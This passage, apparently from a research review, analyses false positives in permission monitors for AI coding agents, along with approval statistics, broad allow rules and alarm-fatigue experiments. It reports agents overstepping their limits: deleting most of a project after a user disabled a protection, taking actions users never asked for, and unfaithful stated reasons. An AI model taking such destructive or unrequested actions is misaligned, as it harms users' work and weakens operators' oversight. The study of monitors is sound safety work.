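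Current monitors are much stronger models, but there is only indirect evidence on whether they still do this. In Liu and colleagues' study, the general-purpose judge's false positive rate roughly doubled on samples that included dangerous-looking words. That judge answered without reasoning, like auto mode's fast first stage but unlike its second stage.

AmPermBench comes closer to testing the effect of a single word. It pairs each request about a test system with one about a production system, and the target names change to match, for example from `job-dev-4812-a` to `job-prod-4812-a`. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode blocked 9.2% of safe actions on the test systems and 34.8% on the production systems.

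The monitor may have been reacting to more than the word. Mistakes on a production system do more damage, so a sensible reviewer would be stricter there. In some tasks, the production requests also come with more protected targets. To separate the effect of the word from that of the stakes, researchers would have to use misleading names, such as `prod-copy` for a disposable test machine.

Anthropic's default settings suggest that auto mode would be cautious about such a machine. According to Anthropic, the monitor treats any host or namespace (a named division of a cluster) with "prod" in its name as sensitive until an organisation lists its production systems. Listing the real production systems would remove this kind of false positive, but using a better model wouldn't, because the monitor is following an instruction when it reacts to the name.

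Monitors can also respond to irrelevant marks in the surrounding text. The publisher of the sessions in *SWE-BENIGN* had replaced passwords and other secrets with the word "REDACTED", and some monitors reasoned about these marks as if they were part of the work. For 57.9% of the calls, at least one mark appears earlier in the conversation. Testing a monitor on redacted records may therefore cause some of its false positives.

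Wu and colleagues' twins suggest a different cause of false positives. A typical command in their test is `./tool`, which contains no alarming word, yet the model blocked more than half of the harmless commands when it had only their text. It seems to have blocked them because it couldn't check what they would do. If so, current monitors would be less likely to wrongly block the `echo` warning, whose effect is clear from its text, than an ordinary script whose contents they haven't read.

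No published study appears to have directly tested a 2026 monitor on a large set of commit messages, notes and search terms that mention forbidden commands. Such a test could reuse the commands from the bug reports on keyword filters.

### Does the stated reason explain the verdict?

A rule-based filter's message can misdescribe the command, but it does name the rule that the command matched. A language model writes a reason for each command, so the reason is more likely to fit, but it may not be what produced the verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what influenced the model's answer.

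A monitor's stated reason can be true but unfaithful, meaning that it isn't what caused the denial. Suppose a monitor blocks a restart of a documentation site because the site's name contains "prod", but the stated reason is that the restart would interrupt service. The restart would interrupt service for a few seconds, but an operator who reschedules it for the night will get the same denial because the name hasn't changed.

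In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These percentages can't be applied to current monitors, because both models are old and answering exam questions differs from reviewing commands. A researcher could still test a monitor this way by adding or removing one detail, seeing whether the verdict changes, and checking whether the stated reason mentions that detail.

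In a 2026 experiment, Kudum and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models that review code. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) reports that the models' estimates of the probability that a code change would fail moved by up to 9.6 percentage points when the researchers altered only what they told the models about how serious mistakes would be. A model that justified its estimate entirely by faults in the code would therefore have left out part of the cause.

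This matters for monitors because designers routinely tell them which mistakes to avoid. In auto mode, the two stages receive the same input except for the final instruction, which asks one stage for caution and the other for careful reasoning. Designers can keep such preferences out of the explanation by having the model estimate only the risk and letting ordinary code apply the threshold. One version of the reviewer in Kudum and colleagues' experiment worked this way.

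*Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, includes a small test of what determines auto mode's verdicts. The researchers made an agent propose particular calls by putting instructions in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model. Auto mode allowed some calls and denied others. When the researchers put the same instructions in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. This difference is intended, because an explicit request overrides many of auto mode's rules. A complete reason for a denial would therefore have to include the absence of a request from the user. "This command deletes data" is true whether or not the user asked for the deletion, so it only partly explains the verdict.

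A monitor's stated reason can go beyond its evidence, even when that evidence is good. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a command meant to update a database reduced its file from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and Caper blocked it for "data loss". The reason was true, because the command had removed three tables. But compacting a database can shrink the file without losing any data, and the report given to the model included only the change in size. The same inference would produce a false positive with a false reason after a harmless compaction.

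Users' impressions can't establish whether a monitor's stated reason is the actual reason it blocked an action. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that when auto mode stopped a session, the explanation made sense and the agent had been drifting from the original request. The engineer could judge whether the explanation fit what the agent did, but not whether it was why the monitor blocked the action.

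Claude Code makes part of the reason easier to check by naming the rule that the monitor matched, such as "[Data Exfiltration]", which covers private data leaving the organisation. Operators can look up the rule's full wording. Anthropic suggests listing a destination as trusted if the monitor doesn't recognise it. For a one-off action, the operator only needs to say in the next message that they wanted it.

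The label can still mislead. Auto mode could deny an ordinary push to a company's own repository as data exfiltration if nobody had listed the destination as trusted. The label would then identify the rule correctly but misdescribe the push, as a keyword filter's message can.

Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish a failed check from a judgment about the command. When the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode returns no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action but marks it "Not run" instead of reporting that the monitor found it unsafe. OpenAI's Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

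## Usage records and surveys of approvals and overrides

When a filter or monitor holds a command for approval, the operator can override the hold for that command alone or for many later ones as well. The table lists the main overrides in Claude Code from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Override | Example | What the operator lets run |
|---|---|---|
| One approval | "Yes" when the agent proposes `npm test` | That command, once |
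| Standing exception | "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" | Every matching command in the same project |
| Broad allow rule | `Bash(python:*)` in the settings file | Any Python program |
| Prompts switched off | Starting a session in bypass mode | Any command |

Other agents have similar options. Kiro's prompts include "Allow once" and "Create allow rule", and its `trust-all-tools` setting turns prompts off. The equivalent in Codex is called Full Access.

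An operator may forget a standing exception that is still in force. According to Anthropic, "don't ask again" expires at the end of the session for file edits but is permanent for a shell command in that project. An exception can also cover more than the operator intended. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex proposed a short script, and one of the possible answers was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The command `sed -i` edits files in place, so choosing that answer would also exempt later edits to other files from approval.

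*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval systems, describes a trade-off in which "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the operator trusts. An exception that stops prompts for false positives also stops them for any dangerous command that matches it.

### Approval rates in Claude Code and Kiro

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%, along with several other figures. In November, Giri and Raina gave comparable figures for Kiro from one week of interactive command-line sessions. A dash means the company published no figure.

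| | Claude Code | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts approved | 93%, later 97% | 97.1% |
| Plans rejected | 39% | – |
| Tool calls that led to a prompt | – | 15.8% |
| Interactive sessions that began with prompts off | 25% | 13.4% |
| Command-line users with a hand-made shell allow rule | 49.5% | – |
| Users who had bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | – |

For every 1,000 tool calls, Kiro showed 158 prompts, of which users approved about 153 and refused about five.

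Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted approvals, so the rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could have several causes. Operators may have become less attentive. Newer models may also have proposed fewer unwanted commands. Some operators had moved to auto mode, so a different group was answering the prompts.

The 62% is hard to interpret because it combines very different overrides. A user who once exempted `npm test` counts the same as one who never sees a prompt.

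The figure for hand-made allow rules is more informative. Anthropic adds that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter such as Python or Node, which it considers almost equivalent to allowing any command because an interpreter can run any program. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule by hand wrote a broad one if these are shares of all active users, but only about half did if they are shares of the users with hand-made rules.

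### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users are clicking without reading, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That weakens the argument considerably, because if nearly all prompted commands are harmless, a careful operator will also approve nearly all of them.

Suppose operators refuse every unwanted command they read about and approve everything else. The refusal rate is then the share of prompted commands that are unwanted multiplied by the share of prompts that operators read. Each row below gives a 97% approval rate.

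| Prompted commands that the operator wouldn't want | Prompts that the operator reads | Prompts approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 97% |
| 6% | 50% | 97% |
| 15% | 20% | 97% |
| 30% | 10% | 97% |

If a true positive is a command the operator wouldn't want, the first column is the precision of the prompts. The approval rate alone therefore isn't enough to determine either how precise the prompts are or how carefully operators read them.

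An operator's approval rate is poor evidence of whether they catch dangerous commands. If one prompted command in 1,000 is dangerous, catching all of them instead of none would lower the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. At a refusal rate of 3%, refusals would outnumber dangerous commands by 30 to one, so most refusals would have to be for other reasons, such as the operator disliking the agent's approach.

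Language-model monitors approve actions at about the same rate as people do. Kiro's monitor allowed roughly 97% of the actions it reviewed, and OpenAI's allowed about 99%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the approval statistics for people, because the actions reviewed were different. But monitors aren't subject to fatigue from repeated prompts, so approval rates this high can occur without it.

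The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users don't accept everything the agent proposes, but it doesn't necessarily show that they pay more attention to plans than to commands. A plan contains many decisions, and users may reject it because they object to any one of them. If users objected to 3% of individual steps, and their objections were independent, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps. Users could therefore be equally careful with plans and commands despite the different rejection rates.

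Independent records also show that users often correct their agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work after about half of their prompts. They mostly did so after the agent had finished a turn, when they could look at the result. At a permission prompt, the operator instead has to predict what a command will do, often from its text alone.

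### Overrides that are harder to explain

Careful reading is a less likely explanation for the broad allow rules and the sessions with prompts off. An operator who has approved `npm test` 20 times has good reason to exempt it, but having approved 20 harmless Python scripts is a much weaker reason to exempt every future script, because the next one can do something different.

UpGuard (2026), a security company, found many such rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub:

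| Permission in the settings file | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Delete files with `rm`, with any arguments | 22.2% |
| Push to a shared repository with `git push`, with any arguments | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Start another shell with `bash` | 2.6% |
| At least one deny rule | 1.1% |

If an operator allows `rm` with any arguments, `rm -rf dist/` runs without a prompt, but so does a command that deletes irreplaceable files, unless another rule applies. Developers normally keep these settings files out of public repositories, so the sample may over-represent careless users. It also counts files instead of people.

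Claude Code may have suggested some of these rules to the operators. UpGuard notes that when a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to add a rule allowing them, and the proposed rule sometimes covers a command with any arguments. A few quick approvals can therefore become a permanent permission that the operator never considered in detail.

Operators who switch prompts off may still supervise the agent. Some run agents on isolated machines, and others watch the agent work. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to 9%.

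Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Part of the change may reflect the default settings, since every user starts with prompts on. Watching is also a poor substitute for approval when a command does damage quickly, as when `rm` deletes a folder before anyone can react. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32% of cases).

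A review of sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged in May and June 2026 provides stronger evidence that people approve things they shouldn't. A language model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had explicitly asked for them. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

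Even this doesn't prove that an operator saw the harmful command and clicked "Yes", because an earlier allow rule may have let it run. The flagged sessions are also unusual, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions operators refused.

Researchers can directly measure how often unwanted actions get through only when they know which actions those are. They knew this in Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers and in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which compared how well human approval of each action, automated review and user-written rules blocked actions that went too far.

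### Approvals in reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports, Codex for 61 and Cursor for 37.

Harm occurred in 158 of the cases. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing damage. The researchers excluded cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, used an agent to label the full set, and checked the agent's labels.

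User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports (36%). The researchers divided these into two overlapping categories:

- **Automatic approval (80 reports).** The user had let actions run without a prompt, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.
- **Uninformative approval (31 reports).** A prompt appeared, but the user couldn't work out the effect from the command. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but what it does depends on the contents of the script.

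The second category shows that reading a prompt carefully isn't always enough to judge the command. For example, an operator couldn't tell from `python3 setup.py` alone which files it would change.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. The reports can show that this happened to some people, but not how common it is or how much it raises the risk of damage. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code sessions begin with prompts off. The 28% alone doesn't show that automatic approval is dangerous, and its closeness to the 25% doesn't show that it is safe, because the two percentages describe different products, periods and units.

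One of the reports comes close to documenting harm from a false positive. A Cursor user wanted the agent to clean up duplicate files, but Cursor's deletion protection blocked it. The user turned the protection off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The block was a false positive judged by what the user wanted, and the override it prompted left the rest of the project unprotected.

### What operators say they do

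Surveys can ask about attention, which click logs don't record. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited 124 through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific, a service that supplies paid research participants. These 203 remained from 583 submissions after the researchers removed those that were incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable.

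Survey respondents reported how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The types included reading sensitive files, running destructive or privileged commands, and using the internet or outside tools. Of the respondents, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among the 105 people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

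The 61% is less alarming than it sounds because it counts anyone who was lax about even one type of action. No single type exceeded 36%, and the lowest figure was 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Skipping a close review can also be reasonable when an action is familiar or carries little risk, and the researchers describe it as a habit rather than a mistake. They didn't ask about allow rules, so some careful respondents may have exempted the routine commands that others approve quickly.

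People who were careful with code were generally no more careful with commands. An exception was people who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new code), who were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without close review. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Of the respondents who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. People who delegate more may hear about more problems, and some may rely on watching the agent instead of reading its requests, so the difference doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes people careless.

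The answers also support the idea that most refusals have little to do with danger. When asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% of respondents said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked about permission requests in more detail. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the interviews to write a survey. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one statement.

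| Statement about permission requests | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Checks unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims requests | 33.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |

Many respondents therefore seem to save their attention for requests that look risky, which is sensible if most prompts are for harmless commands. But this also makes them rely on the same surface features that text filters use. They look carefully at a request containing `rm` even if it only deletes a build folder, and may not check a harmful script that has an ordinary name.

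The interviews suggest how people lose this attention. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast agent. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so a tool shouldn't take it as evidence that the user wants a standing permission. This applies directly to Claude Code, which offers to add a rule after several similar approvals.

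Self-reports like these are sensitive to wording. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. Respondents may also overstate how careful they were, or misremember decisions that took less than a second. Both surveys relied on volunteers, who may have had stronger opinions about agents than other users.

### Whether false positives cause overrides

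None of these studies can establish how often a wrong block or a wrong reason led to an override. Logs record that an operator approved a command, but usually not whether the command was harmless, whether the operator read the prompt, or what the operator thought of the reason. For example, approving a wanted deletion and dismissing a false warning produce the same log entry.

The approval rates are especially uninformative about misstated reasons. Claude Code's ordinary prompt reads only "This command requires approval", so an operator who approves it isn't responding to a false reason. The 97% covers all prompts, and Anthropic doesn't separate the few that carry a specific warning. In issue 27957, the only workaround for the false warning about quotation marks was a rule allowing every shell command. A user who adopted it would count towards the 5% with such a rule, but the figure wouldn't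 show that the warning was the reason.

In the surveys, Wu and colleagues asked about approving without close review, and Salerno and colleagues asked how people handle requests and what makes them more or less careful. Neither study reports how often respondents had received a false reason or what they did afterwards. The complaints about fatigue are about the number of prompts, which would be tiring even if every message were accurate.

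A more detailed log could help show whether false positives are linked to broad allow rules. It would have to record the rule behind each prompt, the message, how long the operator took to answer and any change to the settings soon afterwards. Reviewers would then judge a sample of the commands and messages without knowing how the operator had responded. If operators added broad allow rules more often after false positives than after correct flags, that would be evidence of a link.

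A correlation between seeing more false positives and switching prompts off would not prove that the false positives were the cause, because people who give their agents more work see more false positives and also have more reason to want fewer interruptions. To separate the two explanations, a company could randomly assign some users a filter with fewer false positives and compare how many users in each group later switched their prompts off.

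## Experiments on false alarms and human vigilance

Experiments can measure how many dangerous commands people miss, which usage records can't show.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

For the trial it reported in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

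The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The counts in the table were calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check on auto mode, since they refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed.

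Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode stopped in this trial. That matters because a tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would also have caught about 14% of the dangerous commands.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that needed no action. But fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the misses. If testers had caught about 17% throughout, they would have refused about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and missed 874 instead of 910. Earlier work with agents may have given some testers a habit of approving prompts, but the trial couldn't detect this.

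Fatigue may not even have caused the drop. Anthropic doesn't say whether the number of prompts a tester saw before the dangerous one was random. Suppose the dangerous prompt appeared after half an hour, when careful testers had answered 20 prompts and hasty ones 60. If careful testers catch 17% of dangerous commands and hasty ones 5%, the results would show the same drop even if nobody's attention had declined.

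The artificial setting could have biased the results in either direction. Testers had no work of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than an operator has, but people who know they are being evaluated may take extra care. It is also unclear how well they knew the shell, because the announcement calls them professional testers while Anthropic's chart of the results calls them paid developers.

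Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the trial in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. These problems probably don't fully explain the gap between 14% and 89%, but 14% is a poor estimate of how often operators catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

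### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

People did much better in a browser game that asks the player to approve or deny an AI agent's commands against the clock. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs of the game. Players caught 66% of the threats on average. The table also includes three harmless commands that players often refused.

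| Command | Right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as `rm -rf /` | deny | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system's settings | deny | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | deny | 33.4% |
| Reading passwords and keys outside the project | deny | 35.0% |
| `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)`, which stops the program using a network port | approve | 43% |
| `rm -rf dist/`, which clears the build folder | approve | 45% |
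| `npm config set registry https://npm.internal`, which selects a company's own package server | approve | 59% |

Players denied 88% of the obviously destructive commands and 45% of the requests to clear a build folder, which developers do every day. Clearing a build folder was one of three harmless commands that Wauters chose because players often blocked them, and Wauters gives no average for all harmless commands. Over-blocking was still common, since about 35% of players caught every threat but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

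Players most often missed the threat in `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. The name suggests a routine report, but the script sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script's contents in a log just above the prompt. Many players evidently relied on the command's wording, as a pattern filter does, although some may not have had time to read the log.

The game's mix of commands limits any comparison with real work. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them, so it made sense to be suspicious. An equally suspicious operator who meets one dangerous command in 1,000 would bring work to a halt. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the players' 66% and the 14% in Anthropic's trial, though the commands differed too.

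The clock also distorts the results. Players lost points and had to wait a couple of seconds after each wrong answer, but answering quickly let them see more commands. Their miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose towards the end of a run. Wauters points out that the stress of the clock running out could have caused the rise. Runs of about ten decisions are also too short to test what happens after 50 prompts.

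### Fewer needless prompts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant. Everyone supervised the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The three groups differed in how the system chose which actions needed approval, which changed how many needless prompts people saw.

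| | All actions | Actions chosen by a model | Actions chosen by the participant's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were about overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The group with ten well-chosen prompts refused slightly less of the overreach than the group with 18, though the difference is small enough to be chance. If needless prompts had dulled people's attention, the ten-prompt group should have refused more. But the session was too short to test fatigue, since people spent only about two minutes on 18 prompts.

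The participants who wrote rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved most of what the system asked about. The study doesn't show why they approved more than the other groups did. Because the three designs differed in several ways, the study can't isolate the effect of needless prompts.

A simulation can isolate that effect, but only by assuming how people tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a certain number of prompts and then gets worse. After n prompts, the chance of a correct judgment is

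r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the chance falls to 60% after 45 prompts and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65. Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% that it rated riskiest, 42% got through, because the reviewer was less tired.

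Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed curve and that measuring the true one would require a study of real reviewers. In Turan's simulation, a fresh reviewer catches everything, but the testers in Anthropic's trial, published two months later, caught about 17% even early in a session. If real operators resemble the testers, cutting the number of prompts would help much less than it does in the simulation.

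### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists have run experiments that vary the accuracy of alarms since at least the 1990s. In a typical experiment, a person does two tasks at once, and an alarm helps with one of them. An operator who does other work while an agent runs is in a similar position.

Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is trusting that nothing is wrong when the alarm is silent. An operator complies with a command filter by stopping or checking a flagged command, and relies on it by leaving the other commands unchecked. In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance, and misses reduce only reliance.

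Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this theory with 32 students. They described the experiment in a 2006 technical report, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, and published the work in a journal the following year. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range, and the student had to report this quickly. One group had no alarm. The other groups had a perfect alarm, one that gave 32 false alarms, or one that missed 32 failures. The researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect.

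The table gives accuracy as d′, a measure of how well people tell failures from normal readings. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and higher is better.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were true | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Accuracy (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to report a failure after a true alarm | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

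Both faulty alarms were right in 60% of trials, but the one that gave false alarms did more harm. Students using it were slower and less accurate than those with no alarm. They still reported 93% of the failures that set off an alarm, so false alarms mostly delayed their response instead of preventing it. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms as real failures.

Misses reduced only reliance, as the theory predicts, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students who had experienced false alarms did worse at the joystick task even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. An operator who has lost trust in a filter might similarly start checking commands that it didn't flag. That could catch some of the filter's misses, but the operator's other work could suffer.

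The experiment had only about eight people in each group, so the exact figures are uncertain. The group with false alarms heard 72 alarms, compared with eight in the group with misses. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the interruptions themselves may have caused part of the harm. Command filters have the same problem, because more false positives mean more interruptions.

### When people ignore alarms

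The "cry wolf" effect occurs when people respond slowly to true alarms, or ignore them, because they have had many false ones. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured the effect in 138 students who received alarms while doing a demanding task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all alarms or to none.

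Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy if people can't tell true alarms from false ones. When 25% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 25% makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), while a person who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. However, matching misses 75% of the true alarms and ignoring misses all of them, which is unacceptable if a miss does far more harm than a needless response.

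Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants and varied the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%. When participants couldn't check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most participants ignored a significant number of alarms. This effect was much weaker when they could check an alarm against other data. Making the check more laborious didn't change that, but giving participants another task did affect the result.

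An operator can check a prompt for `rm -rf dist/` more easily than one for `python3 setup.py`. Based on Manzey and colleagues' results, false positives should do more harm when the operator is busy or the prompt offers no practical way to check the command. The `npm run analyze` example suggests that having the information on the screen isn't always enough.

People may also think they have checked when they haven't. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that made a test fail, but often missed silent ones while feeling confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which a new display of an agent's actions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully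 improve their accuracy. Both papers concern reviewing an agent's results rather than approving its commands.

### How responses change with experience

In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) studied how people adapt to an alarm over time. In the experiment, 125 students did a joystick task while an alarm warned of threats in a set of images. They could act on an alarm without checking, ignore it without checking, or switch screens to look at the images. The table compares the first and last 25 of 100 trials.

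| Share of alarms that were true | Acted without checking | Ignored without checking | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 66% → 59% |
| 33% | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 63% → 54% |
| 46% | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 85% → 65% |
| 57% | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 65% → 40% |
| 67% | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 65% → 44% |

Students with the least precise alarm learned to ignore about a third of the alarms, a clear cry-wolf effect, but they still checked most of them. Students with more precise alarms also checked less over time, because they increasingly acted on the alarm without looking. A decline in checking therefore doesn't always mean that people have come to distrust the alarm.

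Ignoring alarms was often sensible in this experiment. Schuler gives a rule for when checking is worth more than ignoring. If p is the share of alarms that are true, checking is the better choice when

p > cost of checking / (value of catching a threat + cost of missing one)

Students lost about four points on the joystick task when they checked an alarm, gained at most five for a correct response, and lost none for a miss. Checking alarms was therefore better than ignoring them only if more than 79% were true.

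The result is very different for a dangerous command. Suppose that checking a prompt takes ten seconds and missing a dangerous command wastes eight hours of work. If checking would reveal the danger, it is worthwhile when more than about one flagged command in 2,900 is dangerous. By this rule, an operator should check every command flagged by a filter with a precision of 7.7%, CARE's figure when one command in 1,000 is dangerous, even though more than nine in ten flags are false positives.

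### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier studies in 2007 and produced a widely used estimate that an automatic aid must be about 70% accurate to help at all. According to Schuler's summary, an aid's benefits outweighed the harm from its errors only above that level. Dixon and colleagues' experiment fits this estimate, since neither of their two alarms with 60% accuracy left people better off than no alarm.

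Schuler's pooled analysis of 22 studies also found a threshold near 70%, but for a different measure. As the share of true alarms rose, people checked alarms less often and more often acted on them without checking. The two trends crossed at about 70% true alarms. The checking trend comes from only three articles, so the crossing point is uncertain.

Wickens and Dixon's threshold is of little use for command filters because it is based on overall accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, CARE would judge 99.1% of commands correctly, far above the threshold, despite its low precision. A filter that never flagged anything would judge 99.9% correctly. Overall accuracy is more informative in laboratory experiments such as Dixon and colleagues', where half of the trials contained a failure.

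### Air traffic controllers

The strongest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers at work. In the United States, software warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined flight tracks and controllers' responses around 495 of these alerts. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres.

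At air traffic control centres with more false alerts, controllers left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that these controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. The controllers seem to have ignored alerts that didn't need a response. They had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered five centres and 497 alerts, with a false alert rate of 47%. It also found that aircraft came too close no more often at centres with more false alerts.

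The share of true alerts was about the same as in Dixon and colleagues' experiment (55% and 56%), where false alarms made people much slower. The most likely explanation for the difference is that controllers watch the traffic themselves and often see a conflict coming, so they don't depend on the alert. They are also trained professionals, while the laboratory participants were students using an unfamiliar gauge. An operator who follows an agent's work closely may resemble a controller, but one who returns from another task to find a prompt has much less information for judging it.

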